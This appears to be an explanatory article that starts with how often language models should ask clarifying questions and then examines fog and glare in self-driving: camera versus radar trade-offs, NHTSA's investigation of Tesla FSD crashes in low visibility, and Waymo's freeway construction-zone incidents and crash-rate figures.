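One remedy is to judge a reply by what happens later in the conversation. Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 method that simulates the user's next turns during training, so that a clarifying question can be rewarded for the better answer it leads to. The makers of Jais 3 took a more direct approach and trained their model to ask about some ambiguous misspellings.

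Asking for clarification too readily also has a downside. Suppose a model flags 70 per cent of ambiguous questions and half of clear ones as ambiguous, and asks the user about every question it flags. Each ambiguous question has two equally likely meanings, so answering it without asking is wrong half the time. An error counts as a loss of 1 and a clarifying question as a loss of 0.1.

| Per 1,000 questions | 575 ambiguous, as in Su and Cardie's sample | 100 ambiguous |
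|---|---|---|
| Useful clarifying questions | about 400 | 70 |
| Needless clarifying questions | about 210 | 450 |
| Errors avoided | about 200 | 35 |
| Net saving | about 140 | −17 |

This behaviour is valuable in the first case and slightly harmful in the second, so a developer needs to know how often real users' inputs are ambiguous. Nahum and colleagues tested their score as a trigger for clarifying questions, while limiting how many could be needless. The score led to slightly more accurate final answers than the other uncertainty scores did.

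It is unclear how often people would ask in the same situations. Su and Cardie compared only which kinds of ambiguity models and people identified. People more often pointed to missing scope, such as whether "where" meant a continent or a single battle, while models more often pointed to shared names. In other experiments where information was missing, most of the Grenoble schoolchildren still gave the captain an age, but listeners often left gaps in their transcripts of noisy speech.

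## Does driving in fog and glare need better software or better sensors?

Driving in fog and glare probably needs both. Software can make a camera-only car safer in fog by detecting when the cameras can't see far enough and slowing the car in time. Radar can detect some things cameras miss, so the car doesn't have to slow down as much. Nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility have raised doubts about whether Tesla's software can detect when its cameras are impaired, but the US regulator hasn't decided whether there is a defect. Extra sensors don't solve every problem. Several Waymo robotaxis, which have radar and lidar as well as cameras, have driven into closed freeway lanes.

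### Musk's case against radar

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended relying on cameras by arguing that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and trained networks should be able to drive too. He also wrote that Tesla's cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes both arguments and replies that a car should use radar because radar can detect obstacles beyond the range of sight.

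The first argument works for conditions in which people drive well. Fog is a doubtful case, because it distorts drivers' sense of their own speed. Musk also called cameras and neural networks the "only way" to a general solution, but that doesn't follow from people being able to drive by sight.

The second argument can be right for a real system, but not for an ideal observer, which could ignore a useless sensor. Suppose software has to decide whether a stopped car is ahead, and both answers are equally likely. The camera's d′ is 3 in clear air and 0.2 in fog, while the radar's is 1 in both. Their noise is independent and equally strong, and a positive reading always favours "stopped car".

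| How the software combines the readings | Correct in clear air | Correct in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 93% | 54% |
| Equal weight for each sensor | 92% | 66% |
| Camera always has three times the radar's weight | 94% | 60% |
| Weights change to suit the conditions | 94% | 69% |

A crude combination of camera and radar does slightly worse than the camera alone in clear air, as Musk's argument suggests, but much better in fog. Even with radar, getting the best result in both conditions requires software that can detect when fog has impaired the camera.

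Musk may not reject all radar. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the electric-car site Electrek, describes a private message in which he accepted that high-resolution radar plus cameras would work better than cameras alone. He reportedly said that no satisfactory radar was available at the time.

### What reaches each sensor

Fog makes a camera's whole view less clear, but glare can hide part of it completely. A very bright light can push part of the sensor to its maximum reading, and that part then gives the same value whether it faces a pedestrian or an empty road.

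Jalopnik claims that fog and glare have little effect on radar or lidar. This is about right for radar. Car radar typically uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Sunlight hardly affects them either. But radar gives a coarse picture. It can't detect painted lane markings or what is printed on a sign, and it can confuse a stopped car with a metal object beside or above the road.

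The claim overrates lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light, usually infrared. Fog scatters this light about as much as it scatters visible light, and each pulse has to cross the fog twice. The formula that Fauzan and Surya used for their photographs implies that, when visibility is 100 metres, about 14 per cent of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches a camera directly. A lidar pulse sent to the same object would return with about 2 per cent of its clear-air strength. In compensation, lidar supplies its own light, filters out most sunlight, and can use timing to separate a car's echo from many of the earlier echoes off the fog.

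Software might also get more out of the same camera. In April 2025, Tesla claimed that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the loss of performance that glare causes, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) released when it closed the first phase of its Tesla investigation. The claim could be partly true if detail disappears when the car converts raw sensor readings into an ordinary picture, because software could then use the raw readings instead. But software can't recover detail where the sensor has reached its maximum, because the detail was never recorded.

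### Nine Tesla crashes

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. It now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, including the fatal one and another that injured someone. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall.

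The alleged defect is in the warning system. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced software meant to detect degraded visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, that software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

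NHTSA made these observations about particular crashes. It says only that the data "raise concerns". It has not found that the whole fleet has a safety defect, or that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. The opening document for the engineering analysis, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), gives Tesla's estimate that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That is weaker than saying it would have prevented them. In March, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

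There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying every relevant crash, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

### "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, the agency asks for all material related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier. The agency thinks the document is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't reveal what the document contains, and the title alone is not evidence that Tesla's engineers considered the cars unsafe without radar.

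NHTSA also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which would help show how much information the cameras lose. It asks, too, how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the software that detects poor visibility. A very small number would support the view that the system loses accuracy because its training included too few examples of these conditions.

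The agency also wants video from each crash, both with and without the software's annotations. If an attentive person could see the vehicle ahead in the plain recording, the cameras captured enough information for better software to have detected it. If nobody could, that would suggest the cameras hadn't captured enough, though LAION-C shows that people can also miss information a network can use.

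Other requests concern the driver. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It also asks whether 15 public claims imply more capability than the system has. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and in another, Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in a whiteout. The agency says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to intervene.

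Tesla had until 12 August to respond or risk civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". By early December there was no sign of a public answer from Tesla, a recall or a decision to close the case.

### A warning in time to stop

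A car with poor visibility can still be safe if it drives slowly enough. The distance it needs to stop is

v × r + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, r is the delay before it brakes and a is how hard it brakes. Suppose the cameras can detect a stopped vehicle 50 metres away and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The delays below are only examples.

| Who brakes | Delay | Highest speed that allows the car to stop in time |
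|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5 seconds | 83 km/h |
| Attentive driver | 1.5 seconds | 65 km/h |
| Driver who first has to respond to a warning | 3 seconds | 46 km/h |

The software can therefore drive faster than a person and still stop in time, but only if it detects the vehicle. If it doesn't, the driver has to take over, which is the slowest response in the table. The driver needs three seconds, so an alert that sounds immediately before impact comes too late.

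Slowing down is the driving equivalent of abstaining, but a car that brakes for every patch of mist will annoy its passengers and may get hit from behind. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. Radar that could reliably detect a stopped vehicle at 150 metres would ease this trade-off, because the car could drive faster and still stop in time.

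A car without a driver has no one to hand control to, so in fog too thick for its sensors it has to slow down or stop by itself. Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi, which typically has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September 2026. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, which relays Electrek, reports that Tesla's guide for emergency workers lists moderate fog, rain and snow among the Cybercab's operating conditions.

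### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo's recent problems on freeways don't seem to have involved poor visibility. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to counts in The Washington Times (2026). In the Phoenix area they passed signs about ramp closures, and near San Francisco seven cars drove between cones marking a closed lane. A passenger in another May incident told CBS News that he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

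Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. The recall listed two possible causes. The software might fail to recognize a construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first could happen when a layout is unfamiliar, since closures vary and a training set can't include every layout. In the second, the software chooses the wrong action, which clearer images or another sensor wouldn't necessarily fix.

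A separate recall more clearly involved a failure in how the car responded to a hazard, not in how its sensors detected it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a lane that could be too flooded to cross and then "slow but not stop".

Waymo began returning to freeways in July, starting in Phoenix, Engadget reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. That month another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they had repeatedly entered construction zones.

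The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action, so the changes Waymo made after May did not cover these cases. Waymo says the encounters on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, but its cars still run on surface streets in California.

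### Crash rates without the weather

Waymo's cars can have this weakness and still crash less than people do. Waymo analysed more than 270 million of its driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. The Los Angeles Times separately analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but this doesn't confirm the 82 per cent figure.

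Neither figure, as reported, separates fog or rain from clear weather, and an average can hide a large difference between conditions. As an invented example, suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 97 in clear weather and 3 in fog, and an automated fleet covering the same roads has 12 in clear weather and 6 in fog. The fleet has 82 per cent fewer crashes overall but twice as many in fog. Waymo's cars may well be safer than people in fog too.

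Tesla's comparisons with human drivers are in dispute. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading. Outsiders also have trouble checking individual crashes. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* reports that Tesla blacked out the crash narrative and software version in its federal reports on two fatal crashes.

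We can't tell from nine crashes whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver, because nobody has published how far it drives in fog. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by car model and driving mode, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not include that distance.
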